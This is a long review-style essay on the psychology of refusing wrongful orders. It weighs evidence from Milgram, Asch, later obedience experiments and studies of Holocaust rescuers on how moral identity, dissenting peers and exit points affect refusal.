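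In the second experiment, nine of the 31 people under orders refused to kill live beetles, but only one refused to destroy dead ones afterwards. Most of these refusers evidently objected to the killing rather than to the machine or the mess. Götz and colleagues also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat under stress. It kept rising in those who had gone through with the killing and stayed level in those who had refused. This fits the idea that refusing settles the conflict, although running a grinder full of supposedly live beetles is stressful in itself.

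These results support the first half of the argument better than the second. Most people felt a conflict, but most of those under orders still obeyed. The researchers did not measure moral identity, so nobody knows whether the people who refused were the ones who cared most about being moral. The reminder may have worked just by making it less awkward to refuse.

*Linking moral identity with moral emotions* (Lefebvre and Krettenauer, 2019), a later meta-analysis, adds some support for the idea that acting immorally feels worse to people with a strong moral identity. These people reported stronger moral emotions, a category that includes guilt. The correlation was .38 for emotions people said they tended to have and .24 for emotions they felt at a particular moment, which are more relevant to someone sitting at a shock generator.

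### How well it predicts behaviour

Aquino and Reed asked 330 alumni whether they had done voluntary work, such as feeding the hungry, in the past two years. Each extra point of internalisation roughly doubled the odds that they had. But few people differ by a full point, because nearly everyone scores between 4 and 5. A difference of one standard deviation raised the odds by about 35%. In a simulated negotiation described in *Moral Identity and the Self-Regulation of Unethical Workplace Behavior* (2012), where nobody was ordered to lie, people with a strong moral identity lied less than those with a weak one.

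Hertz and Krettenauer combined 111 studies and found an average correlation of .22 between moral identity and moral behaviour (95% confidence interval .19 to .25). The correlation was about the same for helping others, avoiding harm and following professional ethics. But over half of the studies relied entirely on self-reports. Where researchers observed the behaviour, the correlation was .17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in behaviour. At that strength, about 55% of people in the upper half for moral identity would behave better than average, compared with 45% in the lower half.

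The scale's instability probably lowers these figures. If all the change in scores between two sittings were measurement error, correcting for it would raise .17 to about .24, which is still a modest effect. If people's moral identity really does change from month to month, that corrected figure would be too high.

Hertz and Krettenauer found little sign that the average correlation of .22 comes from selective publication. Published and unpublished studies gave almost the same result, though smaller studies tended slightly towards larger correlations. They calculated that it would take 5,066 missing studies with no effect to make the average statistically insignificant. This makes a true correlation of zero unlikely, but a few dozen missing studies could still mean that .22 is somewhat too high.

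The results also varied a good deal from study to study. The ten studies from more collectivist countries, such as South Korea and India, averaged .14, compared with .23 elsewhere, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People in collectivist countries may define themselves more by their relationships and adjust more readily to others' requests. If that explains the difference, moral identity might also predict behavior less strongly when an experimenter is pressing someone to continue, in any country.

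Hertz and Krettenauer conclude that moral identity predicts behaviour no better than moral judgement or moral emotions. It also doesn't seem to be a stronger predictor than deference to authority, which correlated at −.26 with refusal in Caspar's 2021 study, although the two results come from very different kinds of research.

No obedience experiment seems to have given participants the moral identity scale before the orders began, so the link between moral identity and refusal is inferred from studies of volunteering, lying and similar behaviour. Neither Caspar in 2021 nor Le and Caspar used the scale. It has only ten statements, so it would be easy to add, but researchers would need to test about 270 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .17. Caspar's 2021 study had 179.

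Management researchers have studied a closer case, unethical acts that benefit a boss or an organisation. In one set of studies, employees who identified with their supervisor were more willing to act unethically on the supervisor's behalf, but this link was weaker among those with a strong moral identity. In other research, people with a strong moral identity were less willing overall to do wrong for their organisation, but a good relationship with their boss increased their willingness as much as it did other people's. The findings conflict on whether moral identity protects people from a superior's influence, and the acts studied were favours rather than responses to orders.

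Even if moral identity strongly motivates people, it could motivate them either to refuse or to obey. Medical Xpress (2007) describes a study by the management researcher Scott Reynolds in which people who saw themselves as moral chose the most extreme ways of dealing with an employee, with some extremely accommodating and others exceedingly strict about the rules. In an obedience experiment, someone that strict about rules might feel bound to finish what he had agreed to do.

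### Conviction about the issue at hand

People's beliefs about a particular act may matter more than how they see themselves in general. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues study moral conviction, the sense that one's position on an issue is a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or custom. They measure it by asking people how much their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs. A person can have strong moral conviction about one issue and none about another.

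Skitka and colleagues argue that such convictions make people less dependent on authority. If a person thinks a duty comes from a moral truth and not from rules or officials, an official who disagrees gives them no reason to change their mind. They tested this by asking Americans how much they trusted the Supreme Court to decide whether doctors may help patients die. People with strong moral convictions about the issue trusted the Court less, whereas religious people tended to trust it more. So the effect of someone's morality on their trust in authority depends partly on whether that morality includes respect for an authority.

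Distrusting a distant court is much easier than defying someone in the same room. In *Opposing Torture* (2012), Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Skitka tested something closer to face-to-face pressure. They measured people's views on torture and later exposed them to a group majority that supported it. Those who had opposed torture with stronger moral conviction conformed less. But the pressure came from peers rather than an authority, and participants only had to defend an opinion, not decide whether to hurt someone or stop hurting them.

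I expect conviction to be a poor predictor in Milgram's laboratory because a predictor has to vary, and nearly everyone believes it is wrong to torture an innocent man, as the predictions Milgram collected suggest. Participants probably differed more in whether they saw what they were doing as torture or as an unpleasant memory test. A person's convictions can also support the purpose of the orders. Someone who believes that medical research is a moral duty may find it harder to walk out.

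### Stages of moral reasoning

Moral reasoning is the only moral predictor examined in Milgram's own participants. Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist then at Yale, argued that people's reasoning about right and wrong develops through stages. People at the lowest stages think about punishment and reward, those at later stages about approval and law, and those at the highest about principles for judging the law itself. He identified a person's stage by asking them to resolve dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scoring their reasons rather than their answers.

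Kohlberg interviewed roughly 30 undergraduates who had taken part in Milgram's pilot sessions. Of the few he placed at the highest stage, 75% had refused to continue, compared with 13% of the rest. The gap is far larger than any found with a questionnaire in this field. It fits his theory, since people who can judge the law by principles should also be able to judge an experimenter.

The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion. If the top group had eight members, for example, an observed rate of 75% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 97%. Kohlberg also interviewed the students after they had obeyed or refused, and defying an authority might change how someone talks about authority. Hardly anyone reaches the highest stage under his later scoring rules, so the original comparison cannot simply be repeated. Milgram thought the findings were suggestive but not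 very strong.

Moral reasoning and moral identity overlap only a little. Among 47 business students, Aquino and Reed found that scores on a written test of moral reasoning had a correlation of .32 with internalisation and only .05 with symbolisation. A person can reason well about dilemmas without caring much about living up to their conclusions, and the reverse is also common.

### People who rescued Jews under Nazi rule

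All this evidence comes from questionnaires and laboratories, where refusing means a few awkward minutes. But people who hid Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe risked their lives. In *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner compared 406 rescuers with 126 non-rescuers who had lived in the same countries at the time. Rescuers more often expressed a sense of responsibility for people outside their own group. They also more often remembered parents who had explained why something was wrong instead of hitting them. The Oliners concluded that rescuers differed from others more in character and upbringing than in their opportunities to help.

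Yet about two-thirds of the rescuers had begun helping because someone asked them to. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the Oliners' data in *The Importance of Being Asked* (2000) and found that a request for help greatly increased the chance that a person became a rescuer. This suggests that some people who did nothing might have helped if someone had asked them.

The way the Oliners chose their sample makes it easy to exaggerate how often people helped when asked. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two-thirds of the rescuers and a quarter of the non-rescuers had been asked. The odds of having been asked would then be 2 to 1 among rescuers and 1 to 3 among non-rescuers, so they would be six times as high for rescuers. This ratio doesn't depend on how many people of each kind the researchers interview, so it is a fair measure of how strongly requests and rescue go together. But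 the share of people who helped when asked does depend on the mix. In a sample with three rescuers for every non-rescuer, it would be about 90%. If only one person in 200 in the whole population had been a rescuer, the true share would be just over 1%.

Requests did not reach people at random either. People in hiding could be killed if they approached the wrong person, so they had good reason to ask those who seemed kind and discreet. Part of the apparent effect of a request may therefore be an effect of character that others had already noticed. Character and opportunity may also depend on each other, since a request may make little difference to someone who doesn't care, and a caring person may not get the chance to help without one.

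An obedience experiment removes some of this difficulty. Every participant in Milgram's baseline condition heard the learner demand to be let out, so differences in character should be easier to see. But hiding a family for two years also differs from refusing an order. Many rescuers never received an order to harm anyone, and rescue took planning, money, secrecy and often the help of a whole household.

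The Oliners did their interviews some four decades after the war. By then, many rescuers had received public honours, and those the Nazis had caught and killed were missing from the sample. Someone who has spent 40 years as a person who saved lives is likely to describe themselves as caring, whatever they thought of themselves in 1942. The research on Rwandan rescuers has the same problem. So does the evidence about requests for help, since a person who turned a family away has good reason to forget being asked.

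## How much does another person's refusal help?

Many rescuers in Nazi-occupied Europe began helping because someone asked them to. Researchers can study a more direct kind of influence in a laboratory by having an actor refuse while the participant watches. An actor who refuses openly and seems to be in the same position as the participant is called a dissenting peer.

### One ally against a group

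The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s how much a single ally can matter, although his participants faced pressure from a group rather than an authority. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) describes sessions in which seven to nine male students took turns saying which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who did this without pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time. But all the students except one were working for Asch, and they agreed on a wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The genuine participant sat near the end of the row, so he heard most of the others answer before he did.

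In those 12 rounds, the 123 participants went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter never did. According to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 article on how social psychologists present their findings, accounts of Asch's work tend to stress the conformity and neglect the roughly two-thirds of answers that were independent.

Participants made errors 3.6% of the time when facing one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three. Fifteen opponents had no more effect than three.

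Having an ally reduced errors much more than the loss of one opponent would suggest. When one other person in the room gave the right answers, participants made a quarter as many errors, which would be about 9% of their answers. FORRT's *Conformity*, a summary from an organisation that promotes open research, gives 5% for sessions where the ally was working for Asch. Asch's figure also covers sessions where the ally was a second genuine participant, which may explain the difference. Participants felt warmly towards the ally and said he gave them confidence, but denied that he was the reason they had held out.

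An ally helped even when the ally's answer was wrong. In some sessions, Asch told one actor to choose a line that was even further from the correct length than the majority's choice. Participants' errors fell to 9%, about the same as with a truthful ally. An actor who chose a line between the majority's answer and the correct one helped less, reducing the majority's effect by about a third. So hearing someone disagree with the group made it easier for participants to say what they saw, and they weren't simply copying the dissenter.

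It's unclear whether another person's refusal would help someone resist an authority. The pressure in Asch's experiment came from everyone agreeing, so one dissenter was enough to break it. The experimenter in Milgram's study could keep giving the same orders no matter how many people refused.

### Milgram's two rebels

Milgram tested the effect of other people's refusal by putting three teachers at the shock generator, two of them actors. One actor read out the word pairs, the other told the learner whether his answers were right, and the participant pressed the switches. At 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out, the first actor refused to go on and sat down elsewhere in the room. The experimenter told the participant to take over the reading. At 210 volts the second actor quit too, and the experimenter ordered the participant to continue alone. By then the participant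 had watched two people defy the experimenter without harm, and both were still in the room and could see whether he continued.

With the rebels present, 4 of 40 participants went to the end, compared with 25 of 40 in the baseline condition. The odds of obeying were 4 to 36 (0.11) with the rebels and 25 to 15 (1.67) without them, a fifteenfold difference. Because the groups were small, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 51, but even a ratio of 4 is a large effect.

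Haslam and colleagues analysed all of Milgram's comparable conditions together and found that the rebels had the second-strongest effect of the 14 features they coded, after the absence of orders to increase the shocks. Their model implies that the rebels cut the odds of obedience about twelvefold when the other features are held constant. However, only one condition had rebels, so this estimate depends on the same 40 people and isn't separate confirmation.

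Milgram also ran the reverse condition, in which two actors urged the participant to obey. In that condition, 29 of 40 participants went to the end, compared with 25 of 40 in the baseline condition. The odds were 1.6 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Obedience had less room to rise than to fall, but odds partly allow for that, and the effect was still much smaller than when the actors refused. The most likely explanation is that the experimenter was already telling participants to continue, so two more voices added little, much as a fifteenth opponent added little in Asch's classroom. The actors' refusal may have had more effect because only the learner had otherwise suggested stopping.

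Companions who favoured stronger shocks may have had more influence when there were no orders to escalate. In one condition, three teachers each proposed a shock level, and the learner received the lowest. Two of the teachers were actors who always proposed an increase, so the participant could hold the level down. Seven of 40 participants went to 450 volts, compared with one of the 40 participants who chose the level alone.

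The figure of 29 out of 40 is the better guide to the influence of obedient peers, though some accounts make that influence look much greater. *On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) reports that more than 90% of Milgram's participants went to 450 volts after watching someone else do so. In the condition it cites, however, a second man pressed the switches while the participant read out the words. Those participants obeyed at that rate while doing a less direct job, not after watching an obedient model.

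### Later experiments

Meeus and Raaijmakers (1986), in *Administrative Obedience*, found that two rebelling peers also reduce obedience when the harm is not physical. The experimenter ordered participants to unsettle a job applicant during a test that would decide whether he got the job. Without rebels, more than 90% obeyed, although they thought the orders were unfair, and the applicant failed and stayed unemployed. When two peers rebelled, obedience fell by about as much as it had in Milgram's experiment.

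The most precise evidence comes from Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, who randomly assigned 600 students at the University of Palermo to six conditions of 100 each. In the basic condition, a psychologist told each student about his research on sensory deprivation, which had caused anxiety, depression and hallucinations. He admitted stopping some people from leaving, and said his career mattered more to him than a person's safety. He then asked the student to write an enthusiastic message recruiting others for a longer version of the study, without mentioning the dangers. In this condition 21% refused, whereas 86% of students who only read a description of the situation said they would refuse.

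In another condition, two women who seemed to be fellow participants objected. One handed back her payment and called the research unfair and "totally wrong", while the other said it was unethical and that she would rather leave than write the message. Refusals rose from 21% in the basic condition to 76%, and the odds of complying fell to about a twelfth of what they had been, close to Milgram's result.

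The researchers also tested whether people need to see the refusal. In another condition, the psychologist told students that the previous participant and some others had refused, and a note on the computer screen repeated that the previous participant had refused. Only 26% of these students refused, five percentage points more than in the basic condition, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

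The women's presence may have mattered because writing the message meant disappointing them. They sat beside the student during the writing time and kept objecting. One student admitted afterwards that they would have written the message if the two women had not objected. Students who scored lower on a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes refused more often overall, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the women's effect depended on these attitudes.

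Two other experiments found little effect. In one condition of Burger's shortened version of Milgram's procedure, participants watched an actor playing the teacher begin the shocks and then refuse to continue after the learner's first grunts. The experimenter then asked the participant to take over. Of the 30 participants in this condition, 19 were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 28 of 40 who saw no refusal.

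On the French game show, the objector was a production assistant who ran on stage when the shocks reached 120 volts and asked for the game to stop because it was too immoral. The host dismissed the objection and carried on. Bègue and colleagues report that 74% of participants still obeyed to the end, compared with 81% in the standard version.

The table shows how many times higher the odds of obeying were without the dissent than with it. A ratio of 1 would mean the dissent made no difference.

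| Dissent | Obeyed without it | Obeyed with it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two peers quit, at 150 and 210 volts (Yale) | 25 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 15 (4.4 to 51) |
| Two peers object beside the participant (Palermo) | 79 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 12 (6 to 23) |
| Participant hears that others refused (Palermo) | 79 of 100 | 74 of 100 | 1.3 (0.7 to 2.5) |
| One peer quits early (shortened procedure) | 28 of 40 | 19 of 30 | 1.4 (0.5 to 3.7) |
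| Assistant interrupts the game (France) | 26 of 32 | 14 of 19 | 1.5 (0.4 to 6.0) |

### Why some dissenters had so little effect

Small samples could explain the French result. Only 19 people saw the interruption, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a sixfold effect. Small samples explain Burger's result less easily, because the largest effect compatible with his data is smaller than the smallest effect compatible with Milgram's.

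But Burger and Milgram measured different things. Burger ended the session at 150 volts. In Milgram's experiment, the first rebel had only just refused at that point, and the second was still taking part. Milgram's participants had another 20 switches on which to change their minds, including all those after the second refusal. Burger's count of obedient participants therefore includes anyone who would have thought about the actor's example for a few more shocks and then stopped.

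Miller argues that the two results cannot be compared because Burger changed three things. His actor refused before the participant had pressed any switches, there was one actor instead of two, and the refusal was less dramatic. Miller also suggests that Burger's participants may not have felt enough conflict to look for a way to stop. A peer's refusal shows people that they can stop, which is of little use to someone who doesn't yet want to. Burger had excluded the volunteers most likely to find the session distressing, and he ended the session before the learner's worst screams.

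Burger took the high rate of obedience as evidence of how strongly the situation pushes people to continue. Miller replied that if the actor's refusal had led people to refuse too, that would also have shown the power of the situation. I think Miller is right, and that Burger's result is weak evidence about the situation in general. But it shows that one mild, early refusal isn't enough to make most people stop by 150 volts.

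Timing alone probably doesn't explain the weak effect. Burger had expected an early refusal to make it easier for participants to stop, since they had not yet given any shocks. The women in Palermo also objected before the student had done anything, and they had a large effect. But their task did not escalate, and the psychologist had made the harm plain before they spoke. Burger's actor quit when the learner had only grunted, so the actor may have looked squeamish rather than principled. Milgram's first rebel quit just as the learner demanded to be let out, which is also when participants on their own most often stopped.

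The number of dissenters fits the pattern better. Two peers refused in Milgram's experiment, in Meeus and Raaijmakers's and in Palermo, and refusals rose sharply. Burger used one peer, and the French show had one objector. Asch's results suggest why the number might matter. His participants erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent and 13.6% of the time against two. A single refuser can seem odd, but if both peers refuse, the participant becomes the odd one out, and the desire to fit in pushes him towards stopping. A single ally can help someone hold out against a group without this pressure, because he only has to break the group's unanimity.

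The dissenter's role may matter too. The assistant on the game show said the game was wrong, but wasn't a questioner and so couldn't show how a questioner gets out of it. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a 2019 version of Asch's experiment from Bosnia and Herzegovina, in which Ušto and colleagues found that participants conformed more to a majority from their own group than to one from outside it. People might likewise follow a refuser more readily if they see him as one of their own. But this can't explain Burger's result, because his actor played a fellow teacher.

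Seeing someone's dissent succeed isn't enough either. The assistant's failure may have taught participants that objecting was useless, but Burger's actor got out of giving shocks and most participants still took over from him.

No experiment here varied the number of dissenters, their timing and their forcefulness separately, so we can't tell which matters most. My guess is that two people who refuse firmly would have worked in Burger's procedure too. Burger suggested that the message would have been clear if participants had seen ten out of ten people refuse, and Miller thought fewer would be enough.

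A drawback of strong effects like those in Palermo is that someone who refuses because his companions do may not have judged the order at all, and might just as readily join them in refusing a proper one. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo acknowledge that the same kind of social cue could lead people to do harm in other circumstances. Peers in these experiments refused only orders that deserved refusal, so the results show that people refuse more wrongful orders when others do, but not whether they get better at telling wrongful orders from proper ones. Asch's data are more encouraging, because participants who heard a badly mistaken dissenter moved towards the right answer rather than his.

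### When authorities disagree

A second authority can also be a dissenter. In one of Milgram's conditions, two experimenters gave conflicting orders, one to stop and the other to continue, and only 4 of 20 participants went to 450 volts. In another condition, one of the two experimenters took the learner's place when the learner was supposedly unavailable, and 13 of 20 participants obeyed. So having two experimenters doesn't in itself reduce obedience, but disagreement between them seems to.

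The condition with conflicting orders had two parts. The first ended at 150 volts, so the figure of 4 out of 20 comes from the second. Twenty people is a small group, but the odds of obeying were nearly seven times lower than in the baseline condition, so the effect is hard to dismiss. Haslam and colleagues complain that few textbooks mention the result.

When two authorities disagree, stopping because one of them says to takes less courage than refusing the only authority present. The participant can end the session and still feel that he has done as he was told. Disagreement between superiors is therefore a good way to prevent harm, but a poor test of whether anyone has learned to refuse.

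### Partners who took turns

Seeing how someone else behaves might also influence people when the other person is a real participant, not an actor. In Caspar's 2021 experiment, partners swapped roles halfway through, so the second agent had already spent half the session receiving the first agent's shocks. The share of shock orders the first agent refused correlated at .51 with the share the second refused. This is about twice the correlation between refusal and deference to authority in the same study. Caspar avoided pairing close friends or relatives, so participants had not simply come with someone like themselves.

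Some of the similarity between partners arose because both did the same version of the task, with the same payment and the same explanation or lack of one. Payment and explanation together accounted for about 15% of the variation in refusal, which alone would produce a correlation of roughly .15 between partners. That leaves most of the .51 correlation unexplained.

The second agents may have learned from their partners that refusing was possible. But their partners had also shocked or spared them, and many people would want to treat a partner the same way in return. Caspar mentions that partners also gave each other similar numbers of shocks in her earlier studies. Hardly anyone disobeyed in those studies, so the similarity presumably came from shocks people were free to give or withhold, which looks more like reciprocity than learning to defy an authority. The experiment can't separate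 learning from reciprocity, but a researcher could do so by having participants watch a stranger refuse to shock somebody else and then take a turn with a third person.

### Does the example last?

Asch's participants lost most of their independence when their ally changed sides. On Asch's instructions, the ally answered correctly for six rounds, and 18 of 27 participants never followed the majority during those rounds. When the ally then joined the majority, participants immediately began making errors about as often as people who had never had an ally. This surprised Asch, who had expected the experience of holding out to strengthen them.

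In interviews afterwards, participants' remarks suggested that the ally's desertion itself had increased their errors. Asch therefore ran the experiment again with an ally who left the room after six rounds, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. Errors rose after he left, but less than when the ally had joined the majority, so part of his influence persisted.

In *Modelling courage*, Nemeth and Chiles (1988) tested whether a dissenter's influence carries over to a different group. People in groups of four judged the colour of a series of blue stimuli. In some groups, one person consistently called them green, in others one person sometimes did, and in the rest nobody disagreed. Participants then judged red slides in a second setting, where a majority repeatedly called them orange. Those who had heard a dissenter conformed much less than those who had not, and those who had heard a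 consistent dissenter were almost completely independent.

Participants could have learned from the dissenter that a person can disagree with everyone else in public and stick to it. He couldn't have helped by supplying the right answer, because he was wrong and had spoken about a different colour, and he wasn't an ally in the second group. If his example did teach them that, people can pick up some of the courage to dissent by watching someone else, even someone they think is mistaken. That would be an example of transfer, an effect of training on situations that differ from those trained on.

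The result has at least two other explanations, though. Participants who heard someone call blue stimuli green may have concluded that other people's colour judgements are unreliable, and so paid less attention when a majority called red slides orange. They had also spent the first part of the session keeping to their own answers while someone contradicted them, so they may have benefited from practice in holding a position rather than from the dissenter's example. Both settings involved naming colours, with no authority giving orders and no victim, so the transfer was between similar situations.

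Asch's basic finding has been replicated many times. *The power of social influence* mentions numerous repeats and variations, many of them with American students. In the Bosnian study, 59% of participants conformed at least once, compared with about 75% of Asch's. But these figures measure how often people give in to a group, so they don't confirm that a dissenter's example carries over to another setting. That claim needs its own replications, and the most useful would test whether people who have watched a lone dissenter later refuse an order to hurt someone.

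## When do refusers stop, and do early exit points help?

Even without a rebel to follow, Milgram's participants stopped more often at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out, than at any other voltage. An exit point is a moment in an escalating series that gives someone a clear reason or opportunity to stop. Exit points may cause people to refuse, or they may only reveal who was going to refuse anyway. If they cause refusal, organisations could get more people to refuse wrongful orders by building exit points into their procedures.

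### The peak at 150 volts

The psychologist Dominic Packer combined the results of eight of Milgram's conditions in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2008). In all eight, people were most likely to refuse at 150 volts. Half of the 320 participants obeyed to the end, but the obedience rate ranged from 30% to 65% across conditions. In conditions where fewer people obeyed, more people stopped at 150 volts. Refusals at other voltages showed no such relationship.

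The learner's cries grew worse after 150 volts and he kept asking to be released, but Packer found no link between the learner's growing pain and refusal. Navarick (2012) mentions one small exception in *Historical Psychology and the Milgram Paradigm*. Refusals seemed to rise slightly at 300 volts, when the learner declared he would give no more answers. The learner withdrew his cooperation at both 150 and 300 volts, whereas he mostly expressed more pain at the switches in between.

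The relationship across conditions is partly arithmetic. Everyone who doesn't obey to the end stops somewhere, so refusals at the most common stopping point will tend to rise as obedience falls. With only eight conditions, a correlation must exceed about .71 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship at another switch. The evidence for the peak is stronger, because it appears in every condition.

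Burger's figures make it possible to work out how rare refusal became after the peak. In Milgram's version with the heart trouble, 82.5% of participants went past 150 volts, and 79% of those reached the end:

0.825 × 0.79 ≈ 0.65

That is the familiar 65%. There are 20 switches from 165 to 450 volts. If q is the chance that a participant quits at any one of them, and it is the same at each, then:

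(1 − q)^20 = 0.79

q = 1 − 0.79^(1/20) ≈ 0.012

About 1.2% of the remaining participants quit at each step. Seven of the 40 had stopped by 150 volts. If all seven stopped at that switch, the quit rate there was 17.5%, about 15 times as high.

The 1.2% figure is based on only seven people who stopped later, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.5%. It is also an average, and the rate probably varied from switch to switch. Small chances also add up over 20 steps, so someone who misses the first exit point may still refuse.

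### Why people stop there

Packer suggests that refusers thought the learner's right to end the experiment overrode the experimenter's orders. The learner had agreed to take part, but once he demanded to be released at 150 volts, the teacher could continue only by shocking him against his will. This would explain why his later screams made so little difference, since participants already knew he had withdrawn his consent and learned only that he was in more pain.

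In Milgram's script, the learner's demand to be released always came at the tenth switch, so the peak in refusals might have depended more on the number of shocks than on what the learner said. The Dutch experiments by Meeus and Raaijmakers help rule this out. The job applicant first asked participants to stop after the eighth of their 15 unsettling remarks. When the experimenter was absent, 36.4% of participants made all the remarks. Navarick reports when the others quit, and his percentages fit a group of 14 people. None of them stopped before the applicant asked. Five stopped at the eighth remark and the rest by the twelfth.

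When the experimenter was present, almost everyone made all 15 remarks despite the same request, so a reason to stop was rarely enough while someone in authority was watching.

A virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment produced a different pattern. Mel Slater and colleagues had participants give up to 20 shocks to a computer-generated learner, who first demanded to leave after the ninth. Of the 24 participants who could see and hear her, only one stopped at that point, while five stopped between the 16th and 19th shock levels. Packer's explanation fits this well, because she has no right to leave as a computer-generated figure, but her distress can still upset people. Navarick offers another explanation, that the participants' stress, which Slater's team measured from heart rate and sweating, rose too slowly for them to act on the first demand.

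Navarick argues that people who quit want to escape their own distress rather than help the learner. As evidence, he cites a conversation in which Philip Zimbardo asked Milgram whether any refuser had afterwards gone to help the learner or asked the experimenter to do so. Milgram replied, "Not one, not ever!" This account relies on Zimbardo's memory. It is also weaker evidence than Navarick suggests, because a teacher who stops the shocks has already given the learner the help he most needs.

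According to Navarick, the value of quitting depends on how much of the task is left:

V_w = V_e − (V_e* / D + V_c)

Here V_w is the value of quitting now, V_e is the value of immediate relief, V_e* is the value of the relief that comes when the task ends, D is the time until then, and V_c is the value of having finished. A person quits when V_w is above zero. Suppose both kinds of relief are worth 10 and finishing is worth 4. With ten minutes to go, V_w is 10 − (1 + 4), or 5, so the person quits. With one minute to go, it is 10 − (10 + 4), or −4, so pressing the last few switches is more attractive than quitting.

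The formula explains why few of Milgram's participants quit near the end, but most of those who quit in virtual reality did so at points where it predicts people will stay. Distress also doesn't easily explain why no second large group quit when the learner screamed at 270 volts. Navarick responds by treating the learner's first demand to be released as the event that makes people consider leaving, and he accepts that it may prompt moral reasoning. This brings his account of the peak close to Packer's.

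### Growing commitment or early sorting?

In 1981, the psychologist S. J. Gilbert proposed that people keep obeying because the shocks rise gradually. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) explains Gilbert's argument that the first switch does little more than signal to the learner that he has made a mistake, and that each later shock is only slightly stronger than the last. Someone who has accepted one shock therefore has no obvious reason to reject the next. Stopping would also raise the awkward question of why the previous shock had been acceptable.

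The learner's demand interrupts this series because it changes something other than the voltage. A participant who presses the next switch anyway needs a justification, such as the experimenter's promise that the shocks cause no lasting damage, and can reuse it for every later protest. Gilbert's idea is therefore compatible with Packer's, because it explains why so few people stop after the demand, while Packer's explains why refusals peak there.

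Research on persuasion shows that starting with a small request can make people more likely to agree to larger ones. But Grzyb and Doliński pointed out in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* that nobody had yet demonstrated this effect in Milgram's procedure. The low rate of refusal after 150 volts doesn't demonstrate it either, because the rate would fall even if nobody's commitment grew.

Suppose that 10 of 40 participants each have a constant 40% chance of quitting at each protest, and the other 30 each have a constant 1% chance. At the first protest, about 11% of the group quits. Most of those who quit are among the 10, so the rate falls to about 8% of the remaining participants at the second protest and 5% at the third. By the tenth, it is close to 1%, because almost everyone who was likely to quit has gone. The other 30 were just as unlikely to quit at the start, but an observer could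 easily conclude that their earlier choices had trapped them.

Some evidence from recordings of Milgram's sessions fits this kind of sorting. Andre Modigliani and François Rochat (1995) studied tapes from the condition that Milgram ran in an office building in Bridgeport, Connecticut, with no visible connection to Yale. They grouped participants' remarks into six categories, from mildest to strongest opposition. Navarick reports that the earlier a participant made a remark in one of the three strongest categories, the more likely he was to quit.

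An early protest may show that a person already found the orders unacceptable. It might also help cause a later refusal, because someone who has told the experimenter that the shocks are wrong would look inconsistent if he then gave 20 more. If so, commitment can lead to refusal as well as obedience. Modigliani and Rochat couldn't separate these possibilities, because participants chose when to protest.

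Protesting doesn't reliably predict refusal. In *Power From the Ground Up*, Hollander (2024) examined participants' first open resistance in a large collection of transcripts and found that it was common among both those who obeyed and those who refused. The timing of the protest appears to be more informative, and its wording may be too.

Another analysis, described in PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026), suggests that before refusers stopped giving shocks, they broke the experiment's rules less often than participants who obeyed to the end. Several followed the procedure perfectly until they refused. This could mean that refusers took the task more seriously and so noticed sooner that something was wrong.

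The comparison may be unfair, however. The most common violation among obedient participants was reading the next question aloud while the learner was screaming. Someone who quit at 150 volts never heard the worst screams, so he had fewer chances to commit this violation. Researchers would need to compare both groups at the same voltages to show that refusers were different from the start.

### What happens when the exit point moves?

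Two of Milgram's conditions allow a rough test of whether an earlier exit point produces more refusals. In the baseline condition, the learner demanded to be released at 150 volts, and 15 of 40 participants refused at some point. In another, the learner was silent until he pounded on the wall at 300 volts, and 14 of 40 refused. Moving the first clear protest ten switches earlier made almost no difference to the number of refusers.

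They did stop later, however. Nobody in the second version refused before the pounding, which is good evidence that the tenth switch itself has no special effect on refusal.

These figures favour the view that an exit point mainly prompts refusals that would have happened anyway. But the groups are small, so the early demand could have raised or lowered refusal by about 20 percentage points. The conditions also differed in more than timing. Pounding on a wall is less explicit than asking to leave, but the silence that followed may have frightened participants more than shouting would have.

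Some protest from the learner seems necessary for people to refuse, since almost everyone obeyed to the end in the pilot sessions without any. The protests therefore caused refusals, even if it mattered little whether the first came at 150 or 300 volts.

An earlier exit point can help the victim even if it doesn't lead more people to refuse. Someone who stops after the 150-volt shock has pressed 10 switches, while someone who stops after the 300-volt shock has pressed 10 more, all of them stronger. With a real victim, those further shocks could cause serious injury rather than only pain.

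### Does permission to stop make people refuse?

If people refuse because they recognise the learner's right to leave, stating this right in advance should produce more refusals. Milgram tried this by having the learner say at the outset that he would take part only if he could leave when he wanted. In that condition, 16 of 40 participants obeyed to the end, compared with 25 of 40 in the baseline.

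As expected, the odds of obeying were higher without the learner's proviso (2.5 times as high, 95% interval 1.0 to 6.1), but the difference is uncertain. The number of people who obeyed Milgram's experimenter also differed by six between two casts performing the same script, so the actors or luck may explain some of the gap. The proviso was not among the features that Haslam and colleagues found to reliably predict obedience.

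The proviso gave the learner a right to stop, but the teacher still had to confront the experimenter to honour it. When teachers could choose the shock level themselves, they could spare the learner without confronting anyone, and only 1 of 40 went to 450 volts. This shows how few people wanted to give severe shocks. But the experimenter hadn't ordered these teachers to increase the shocks, so the result doesn't show that an easy exit makes people refuse orders.

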